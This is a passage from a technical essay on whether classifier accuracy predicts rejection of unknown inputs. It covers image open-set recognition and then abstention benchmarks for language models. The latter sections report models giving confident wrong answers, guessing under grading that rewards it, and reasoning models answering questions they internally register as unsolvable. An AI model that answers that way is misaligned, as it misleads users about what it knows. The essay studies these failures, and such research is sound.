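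The grades are also worth keeping separate because the two problems need different fixes. A new species needs a new class, while a misread photograph of a known species needs a better picture or a better classifier. A joint grade doesn't show which problem is more common. It also depends on the test's mix of misclassified and unknown images, whereas ordinary AUROC is unaffected by the ratio of known to unknown images. On the figures above, GRAM's joint grade would be 50.0% if every image to reject were misclassified and 89.7% if every one were unknown.

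## Why accuracy and rejection might be linked

Vaze and colleagues raised AUROC by retraining their plain classifier on TinyImageNet, but fewer mistakes on known images explain only part of that gain. They offered two explanations for the link between accuracy and rejection, one based on calibration and one on the length of feature vectors. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) added a third in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, based on which features an unknown object activates. Each helps explain why trained networks behave as they do, but none shows that higher accuracy must improve rejection.

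### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among the photographs to which a calibrated bird classifier gives a top probability of 70%, it labels 70% correctly. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, $y$ the true one and $f(x)$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid f(x) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

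Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A classifier that reached this minimum on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues assume that a classifier with a lower test error is closer to this ideal, and therefore better calibrated. They argue that if low confidence is a sign of new classes, stronger classifiers should detect them better.

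The reasoning about mistakes does not extend to new classes, because the true label $y$ in the formula is always one of the known classes. Calibration therefore puts no limit on the classifier's confidence in its prediction for a new class such as the hooded warbler.

Even a classifier with perfect probabilities could be highly confident about a bird of an unknown species. A classifier trained on 100 species estimates how likely each species is, given that the bird belongs to one of the 100. A hooded warbler may not be among them, but if it had to be, Wilson's warbler might be the right answer with 95% probability. Vaze and colleagues define open-set recognition with two separate outputs, these conditional probabilities and a score for whether the image belongs to any known class, but their calibration argument uses the probabilities in place of the score.

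The assumed link between accuracy and calibration is also doubtful. The most accurate ResNet-50 in the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues was badly calibrated. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every image 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP cannot rank one image above another.

### Why training lengthens some features

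The other explanation from Vaze and colleagues starts from the loss itself. The network represents an image as a feature vector $\phi$, and the logit of class $j$ is the product of $\phi$ with that class's weight vector $w_j$. For an image whose right class is $c$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -w_c \cdot \phi + \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot \phi}$$

To see the effect of length, write $\phi = \rho u$, where $\rho$ is the length and $u$ the direction. The loss then changes with length at the rate

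$$\frac{dL}{d\rho} = \sum_j p_j\,(w_j \cdot u) - w_c \cdot u$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. The sum is an average over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. If the right class has the highest logit, $w_c \cdot u$ is above this average, so lengthening the vector always lowers the loss. If $w_c \cdot u$ is below the average, shortening the vector lowers it.

Suppose an image has the logits (1, 0, 0) when its feature vector has length 1. If the first class is right, increasing the length to 3 lowers the loss from 0.55 to 0.09. If the second class is right, the same increase raises the loss from 1.55 to 3.09, and the loss is lowest, at 1.10, when the length is 0.

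Ambiguous images fall in between. Suppose a network with two classes cannot tell certain images apart, so it gives them all the same features, with logits $\rho$ and 0. If a share $q$ of them belongs to the first class, the average loss is lowest at

$$\rho = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The log-odds of the first class are 0.4 if 60% of the images belong to it and 4.6 if 99% do. The length of the feature vector therefore reflects how sure the network can be of the label. A better classifier confuses fewer known images, so it can give longer vectors to more of them. Vaze and colleagues expect the network to treat images from new classes like the uncertain ones, so their vectors should stay short.

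They tested this on CIFAR-10 with six known and four unknown classes, using the lightweight network from their other small experiments. One version had the usual 128 features, and the other had only two so that they could plot them directly. During training, they tracked the average length of the feature vectors for known and unknown test images. In both versions, the two groups began with similar lengths, but the known images' vectors grew much more. With two features, the network can lower all the wrong classes' logits for a hard image only by shortening its vector. That constraint doesn't apply with 128 features and six classes, so the gap in length is more informative there.

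They also plotted the AUROC of three scores during training of the 128-feature version. MSP was clearly worse than MLS. The third score, the length of the feature vector, worked very well even though it contains no information about which class the image resembles. Wang and colleagues projected the features of trained networks into two dimensions and found longer vectors for known images than for unknown ones on both CIFAR-10 and the CUB birds. On their small benchmarks, MLS and the energy score, which both depend on feature length, tended to do best.

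The derivation applies to training images, so it does not show that a hooded warbler must get a short vector. It also assumes ordinary labels, which give the right class a probability of 100%. With blended or smoothed labels, lengthening the vectors indefinitely does not keep lowering the loss. Accuracy can then rise while the features shorten and MLS gets worse, as happened with MixUp, CutMix and the TorchVision 2 recipe. This supports the idea that MLS works partly because of feature length. However, the heavy label smoothing on TinyImageNet improved MLS, which does not fit this explanation.

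### Missing features

Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that a plain classifier scored by MLS detects unknown objects mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than by detecting new ones. A network learns detectors for patterns that help separate the known classes. An unknown object usually activates fewer of these detectors, so its highest logit is lower.

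In a CIFAR-10 experiment with six known classes, known images activated about ten features above a threshold of 1 on average, while unknown images activated about six. Unknown images activated fewer features at all but the weakest activation levels, which would explain their shorter feature vectors.

To check that the missing features belonged to the object and not its background, they used the PASCAL dataset, which includes outlines of the objects in its images. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and kept seven others, including cats and cars, as unknown. They then blurred the object in each known image and recorded which features changed. Some features became less active, suggesting that they detect the object, and others became more active, suggesting that they respond to its absence. Each feature can also have a positive or a negative weight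 for a class.

If the hypothesis is right, an unknown object should lower the highest logit mostly by failing to activate presence features with positive weights. In the unknown image with the lowest MLS, the highest logit was 7.53 below the average for known images. These features accounted for 6.23 of that difference, and absence features with negative weights accounted for another 1.11. Across all 857 unknown images, the presence features with positive weights explained nearly all the variation in the score. The unknown images with the highest scores activated these features more than an average known image did, so their scores gave no basis for rejecting them.

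This experiment gives direct evidence about the mechanism, but its detector was weak, with an AUROC of only 67.1% on this dataset. The blurring also left the objects' outlines intact, so the experiment could have missed features that respond only to shape.

Dietterich and Guyer then tested some predictions, including that MLS would beat Mahalanobis distance. They expected this because MLS weighs features separately for each class, while Mahalanobis distance also counts features that are irrelevant to the class. The table gives their AUROC figures.

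| Known classes | Unknown classes | MLS | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | The other 4 | 88.3 | 87.8 | 59.7 |
| 10 from CIFAR-100 | 10 others | 75.7 | 72.6 | 54.0 |
| 6 from ImageNette | The other 4 | 81.4 | 78.4 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet | SSB, Easy | 81.8 | 78.5 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet | SSB, Hard | 73.2 | 71.8 | 51.5 |

The prediction held on all five tests but doesn't hold in general. On the clean NINCO images, Mahalanobis distance gave the pretrained vision transformer the lowest error rate of any combination of network and scoring method. Networks with richer features may represent unknown objects well enough for distance-based scores to detect them.

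They also predicted that hiding part of a known object would make it look new. When they replaced the known images with blurred versions, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. The drop fits their prediction, but almost any explanation of rejection would predict that blurred objects are harder to recognise.

In the most useful test, Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 more, then tested both on ten classes that neither had seen. They scored each image by its highest logit among the ten known classes only. The extra classes raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6% and made many features more specialised. In the first network, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known images, while in the second a few were active on at most 2%. The second network had learned more distinctions, and an unknown object was less likely to have every feature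 that marks a known class.

Accuracy and rejection could plausibly rise together because both benefit from better feature detectors. A network that separates 100 bird species needs detectors for small details of plumage and bill, and a more accurate network probably has better ones. These give it more details by which to tell a new species from every known species.

Rejection may fail when a new class differs from a known one only in features the network hasn't learned to detect. For example, if a classifier knows Wilson's warbler but not the hooded warbler, the hooded warbler's yellow body, small bill and partly black head raise the logit for Wilson's warbler. Its black throat lowers that logit only if the network has learned to detect black throats, for instance because another known species has one. If no known species does, the black throat may have no effect on the score. *From Coarse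 to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confuse very similar new categories with known ones at high confidence.

A familiar object in the same image as a new one causes the same problem, because it keeps the highest logit high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest first locating the objects in the image, then scoring each one separately.

### Classifiers with the same accuracy and any AUROC

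None of these mechanisms makes rejection depend on accuracy alone, and a little algebra shows that it can't. Take any trained classifier with logits $z_c(x)$ and add the same number to every logit of an image, where the number may differ from one image to the next:

$$z'_c(x) = z_c(x) + b(x)$$

Adding $b(x)$ to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, labels, accuracy, calibration or training loss, because $b(x)$ cancels in the softmax formula. But it raises MLS by $b(x)$. Suppose a Wilson's warbler has the logits (9, 2, 1) and a hooded warbler has (5, 2, 1). MLS correctly ranks the Wilson's warbler higher, 9 to 5. Adding 6 to each of the hooded warbler's logits reverses the ranking, 9 to 11, without changing the classifier's answers.

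Because $b(x)$ can be any function of the image, MLS can rank images in any order. If $b(x)$ were a large random number for each image, the AUROC of MLS would be close to 50%, however accurate the classifier. Other choices of $b(x)$ could bring it to 0% or 100%.

Dietterich and Guyer explain why ordinary training rarely produces such offsets. When they started with small weights and applied weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, each feature's weights added up to almost zero across the classes. The sum stays near zero because, for any feature, the loss gradient's updates to the different classes' weights cancel out, and weight decay shrinks whatever sum remains.

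If the last layer's class weight vectors sum to zero and it has no bias terms, an image's logits average zero, so MLS measures the top class's lead over the average class. MSP depends mostly on the top class's lead over the second-highest class. For example, an image with logits (6, 5, −11) clearly belongs to one of two similar known classes, and it has an MLS of 6 and an MSP of 73%. An image with logits (3, −1.5, −1.5) has a lower MLS, 3, but a higher MSP, 97.8%. MLS can therefore accept a known bird that the classifier can't distinguish from a similar known species, which is probably part of its advantage over MSP.

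A similar construction works for MSP. Divide all of an image's logits by a positive number $T(x)$, called a temperature:

$$z'_c(x) = \frac{z_c(x)}{T(x)}$$

Dividing an image's logits by a temperature keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted label doesn't change, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can take any value between $1/K$ and 100%, where $K$ is the number of known classes. For example, a known bird with logits (6, 2, 1) has an MSP of 97.6%, and an unknown bird with logits (3, 2, 1) has an MSP of 66.5%. A temperature of 0.2 for the unknown bird changes its logits to (15, 10, 5) and raises its MSP to 99.3%. If the temperature stays at 1 for every known image, the classifier's calibration on known images doesn't change either. The calibration argument therefore has a gap, because a perfectly calibrated classifier can have any MSP on unknown images.

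Accuracy can also change while rejection stays the same. Swapping the class names so that every output has the wrong one makes accuracy collapse but leaves MSP and MLS unchanged for every image.

These constructions are artificial, since nobody trains a classifier to add random numbers to its logits, but published methods do change the same quantities. Generalized ODIN, a method for OOD detection, divides a learned function for each class by a learned temperature that depends on the image. Dietterich and Guyer found that the class functions without the division gave the best scores for new classes.

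The link between accuracy and AUROC is therefore an empirical regularity. It depends on the usual training choices, including the loss, starting weights and weight decay, and can weaken when those choices change.

### What a learner can guarantee

A more general question in learning theory is whether any method can reliably learn to reject unknown inputs from known-class data alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this question using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard framework for deciding when a method is certain to improve with more data. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), covers AUROC as well as error rates.

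They call the problem learnable if some algorithm, given $n$ training examples from the known classes, finds a detector that performs within a margin of the best one in the family it can choose from. The margin must shrink to zero as $n$ grows, at a single rate that holds for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration. Requiring a single rate is the main obstacle to learnability.

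If any combination of known and unknown distributions is allowed, the problem is not learnable for any family of detectors that offers a real choice, because known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose half of the known images show warblers and half show sparrows. The unknown images might all be indistinguishable from the warblers, or all from the sparrows. A detector that scores sparrows higher has an AUROC of 75% in the first case and 25% in the second, while one that scores warblers higher has 25% in the first and 75% in the second. Each case has a detector that reaches 75%, but the training images are identical in both, so the algorithm cannot determine which one to choose, however much data it has.

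Fang and colleagues then assumed that known and unknown inputs never overlap. The problem is still not learnable if the number of possible inputs is unlimited and the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, a measure of the complexity of the patterns the family can fit. Ordinary neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension, which is enough to guarantee learning in standard classification. So the property that guarantees good classification of known classes, given enough data, does not guarantee rejection of unknown ones.

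Detection can be learned under narrower conditions. If known and unknown data do not overlap, fully connected networks can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result offers little practical reassurance. If there are only finitely many known datasets and performance is measured by error rate, the task is learnable if and only if a single detector can be close to the best on the known data and on every unknown dataset that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detection algorithm should be expected to work universally.

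Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which unknown data matter. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several settings that are impossible under the uniform definition become possible under the weaker, non-uniform one.

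The theorems are consistent with the correlations between accuracy and rejection. They concern what an algorithm can guarantee for every kind of unknown data, while the experiments use photographs of particular objects, a tiny part of the data the theorems cover.

### Detectors that answer a different question

Li and colleagues make a related argument about existing methods. They say that feature-based detectors test whether an image's features lie far from those of the training images, and logit-based detectors test whether the classifier is uncertain which known label to assign. Neither test is the same as checking whether the image comes from a known class.

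They illustrated the difference by training a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and testing it on dogs. The network had not been trained to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

To measure how common the problem is, they trained a simple linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate known from unknown images using a network's features. Real detectors can't be trained this way because they have no unknown images to learn from. If even the oracle fails, the features probably lack the information needed to separate the two groups. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC error was still more than 5 points with the largest network they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet images.

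Most of the remaining gap between real detectors and the oracle came from features irrelevant to the particular unknown images. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful feature directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others, so a developer couldn't choose them in advance.

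Logit-based detectors have a different form of this problem. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a good classifier should be uncertain about the label. The detectors treated that uncertainty as evidence of a new class, and their AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. In the opposite failure, networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about known images, and detection was close to chance.

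More training data on the known classes can even make rejection worse. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer, which represents uncertainty about its weights, to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, this uncertainty shrank and the model got worse at detecting unknown inputs. A method that relies on this uncertainty becomes less effective as the model learns the known classes.

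Li and colleagues' criticism of the objective is sound, but their conclusion that the approach is fundamentally flawed is stronger than their results support. A score can measure something other than novelty and still rank images usefully, as MSP and MLS often do. The oracle is also linear, so its failure doesn't prove that no detector could use the features. Its errors depend on the network, so better features can reduce them, and they did fall slowly with larger models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. This is close to what the familiarity hypothesis predicts, and it makes the variety of the training classes more important than accuracy on the known ones.

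*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to Li and colleagues and describes its findings as complementary to theirs. It reports a similar gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on different data, but attributes part of one benchmark's poor results to a class from the training data that was mistakenly included in the "unknown" set. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. Such errors are unlikely to explain the results on ImageNet-OOD, whose creators checked its classes by hand for overlap with the known ones.

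## Accuracy and abstention in language models

Questions with no good answer create a version of the open-set problem for language models. A model should decline such questions by saying that it doesn't know, asking for missing details or pointing out a mistake in the question. Answerable questions correspond to known classes, unanswerable questions to unknown classes, and declining to rejection. If the 2021 claim also held for language models, those that answer more questions correctly would also be better at identifying which questions to decline.

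Abstention in language models corresponds only loosely to open-set rejection, because a language model has no fixed list of classes and a question can be unanswerable for several reasons. The answer may be unknown to everyone, as with the number of hooded warblers in 2050. The question may assume something false, as in "Why do hooded warblers have webbed feet?", or leave out necessary information, as in "How much does this bird weigh?" A question may also have a good answer that the model doesn't know. That case is more like a bird of a known species that a classifier is likely to mislabel, so it belongs to failure detection.

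Abstention in language models also depends on both the ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones and the willingness to decline. AUROC measures only the ability, because it covers every threshold. Training largely sets a language model's threshold, so a count of how often the model declines reflects both ability and willingness. For example, a model that declined every question would handle all the unanswerable ones correctly but would be useless.

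### AbstentionBench

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have unknown answers, false premises or answers that have changed since the model's training. Others depend on opinion or lack essential information. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question from mathematics and science problems.

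They measured accuracy on the answerable questions and abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. A small language model judged whether each response declined to answer, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample. The judge saw the correct label for each question, which could have biased its judgments, although its instructions warned that the label might be noisy. The table shows averages over the datasets for some of the models.

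| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | 42 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
| o1 | 80 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 (Qwen 2.5 32B tuned for reasoning) | 80 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B tuned for reasoning) | 81 | 46 |

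Across all 20 models, the correlation between accuracy and recall is 0.46, but it falls to 0.19 without two models that had no instruction training and did badly on both measures. Size made almost no difference, since the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters declined to answer only slightly more often than the one with 8 billion.

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, raised accuracy by 3 and 5 points in the two matched pairs but lowered recall by 20 and 28. If DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 are left out as well, the correlation among the remaining 16 models rises to 0.58. Accuracy and recall are therefore moderately correlated among models with ordinary instruction training, but one change in training is enough to break the correlation, much as MixUp and similar methods did for image classifiers.

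The link between accuracy and abstention also depends on the kind of question. More accurate models declined to answer more often on grade-school mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training, perhaps because a model that knows more of the old answers is more likely to give them.

More accurate models were not reliably better at declining in this study, but it measured rates of declining, so the models that did worse could have lacked either the ability or the willingness to decline. Some evidence suggests they lacked willingness. Reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to decline it. Kirichenko and colleagues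 also found that instructions describing when to decline raised recall without much loss of precision (the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate). This fits a lack of willingness, since instructions are more likely to shift a model's threshold for declining than to give it an ability it lacks.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a reason why a more accurate model might not be better at declining to answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore train them to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and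 the tenth gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. A model that is 60% sure should answer when the target is 50%, because the penalty is 1 point and it expects to gain 0.2. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points and it expects to lose 3.

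Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train models under both grading rules to compare them, but the evidence on existing models fits their argument. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
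| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a confidence target of 50%, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have a net score of −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini would have −51.

The newer model also seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. If it would have matched o4-mini's 24% accuracy by answering nearly everything, then declining 51 more questions in every 100 reduced its correct answers by only 2. The real trade-off depends on how many questions each model could have answered correctly, which the figures don't show. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the benchmark tests whether a model can identify questions it is likely to get wrong, and the results reveal little about how it handles unanswerable ones.

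Reasoning training doesn't always make models decline to answer less often. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The opposite happened with s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards and on the kind of question.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions that penalizes wrong answers, along the lines that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Models are told in the prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Even so, the most accurate models were not the best at declining. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates, the share of wrong answers among the questions they did not get right, were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku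 had only 16% accuracy but a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, Grok 4 about 39% and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 22%.

### Ability and willingness in models of 2026

*AgentAbstain* (2026) separates ability from willingness with signal detection theory. It gives language models tasks that they should carry out and tasks that they should decline. If $H$ is the share of the second kind that a model declines and $F$ the share of the first kind that it declines needlessly, then

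$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching position on a standard normal curve. The discrimination $d'$ measures ability and is zero for a model that can't tell the tasks apart. The criterion $c$ measures reluctance to decline.

Discrimination ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the model's evidence for declining follows normal distributions with equal spread on both kinds of task, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 76% and 93%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer and more capable than GPT-4o, so these two results fit the 2021 pattern.

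From one generation of DeepSeek's models to the next, the ability to tell which tasks to decline ($d'$) barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while reluctance to decline ($c$) rose from 0.49 to 0.76. These figures imply that the newer model declined about 46% of the tasks it should have declined, down from 56%, and 8% of the tasks it should have attempted, down from 13%. A test that counted only the tasks a model should decline would make this look like a loss of ability, when the newer model had mostly become more reluctant to decline.

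The closest parallel to a missing class is in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026). Wilcox, Gao and colleagues wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers on the Arctic and gave each one to eight models in two versions. One version offers the right answer, three wrong ones and the option to abstain. The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so the right answer is missing from the options, just as an unknown class is missing from a classifier's list of classes. Each model answered both versions three times.

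The first two columns below are published figures. The other columns are calculated from published figures and are approximate. The last two columns refer to the version that includes the right answer.

| Model | Declined, right answer present | Declined, right answer removed | $d'$ | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 0.31 | 34 | 92 |
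| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 0.28 | 44 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 0.16 | 40 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 0.06 | 30 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 0.26 | 56 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 | 0.19 | 57 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 | | 52 | 52 |

The last two models declined so rarely that their $d'$ would depend on a handful of responses. The other six have values equivalent to AUROCs of 52% to 59%, far below those in *AgentAbstain*. Removing the right answer made all eight models decline more often, by 5 percentage points on average, but the change was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

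Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. When the right answer was available, GPT-6 Astra answered 37% of the questions and got 92% of those right. When the right answer was removed, it still answered 26% of the questions, and all of those answers were wrong. It may have chosen the best option relative to the others, as softmax compares classes, without checking whether that option was good enough.

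Whether the more accurate models declined better depends on whether accuracy is counted over answered questions or all questions. Among the six models with a usable $d'$, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the most accurate on the questions they answered and also discriminated best. Over all questions, the two Gemini models were the most accurate and GPT-6 Astra was next to last. Neither count is a fair equivalent of closed-set accuracy, because declining raises accuracy on answered questions and lowers it over all questions. A fair equivalent would require a run in which the models had to answer every question.

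The questions are also less reliable than those in an ordinary exam, because language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed a sample. If some of the answers marked correct are wrong, a model was right to decline them, but the test counted that as a mistake.

### Confidence scores for unanswerable questions

The direct counterpart of the 2021 experiments is the AUROC of a confidence score for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured this for five fairly small models (2 to 14 billion parameters) on SelfAware, a benchmark that contains both kinds of question. The score came from a simple classifier trained on two measures of the model's confidence in its own answer.

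| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, right against wrong answers | AUROC, answerable against unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28 | 82 | 56 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 30 | 80 | 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 77 | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37 | 64 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 84 | 67 |

Confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, but it was poor at predicting whether the question had an answer. Wagner found that confidence barely separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones, which matches the result for MSP on misclassified images.

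Here too, the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for correct and incorrect answers, weighted by their shares. These models got most of the answerable questions wrong, so the wrong answers count for more. If the AUROC against unanswerable questions were 85% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, the overall figure would be 60% at an accuracy of 28% and 65% at 42%. Those figures are close to what Wagner measured, so some link with accuracy would be expected from arithmetic alone. AUROC rises with accuracy across four of the models, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen doesn't fit this trend. With only five models and margins of error of about 10 points, the study can't confirm a link or rule one out.

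A classifier trained on the models' internal activations did far better, with AUROCs of 97% to 99%. Much of that performance came from the wording of the questions, since a classifier that saw only the words reached 87%. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from an internet forum, some of which rest on a false premise. On CREPE, the words-only classifier reached 59%, the confidence measures 50% to 58%, and the classifier trained on activations 69% to 73%. Neither result improved steadily with model size.

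Confidence worked much better as a signal to abstain when the question named something unfamiliar. Gemma 2 2B's confidence separated questions about real countries from questions about invented ones with an AUROC of 90%. The familiarity hypothesis for image classifiers would predict this difference, because a false premise made of familiar words contains nothing unfamiliar for the model to detect.

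Being willing to challenge a question doesn't help a model much if it can't recognize a false premise. When Wagner instructed a model to check the premise of each question, it challenged sound premises as well as false ones, because it could not tell them apart. Giving the same instruction only when an internal classifier flagged a question tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) gives the best support for a pattern like the one in image models. It computes a score from the model's internal state just before the answer begins, positive if the model is about to answer and negative if it is about to decline. The sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, larger models in a family generally had a higher AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Larger models are usually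 more accurate, but the trend is with size, and as with the ResNets, the effects of size and accuracy are hard to separate. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions still got a positive score, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to 41% for a Gemma model with 4 billion.
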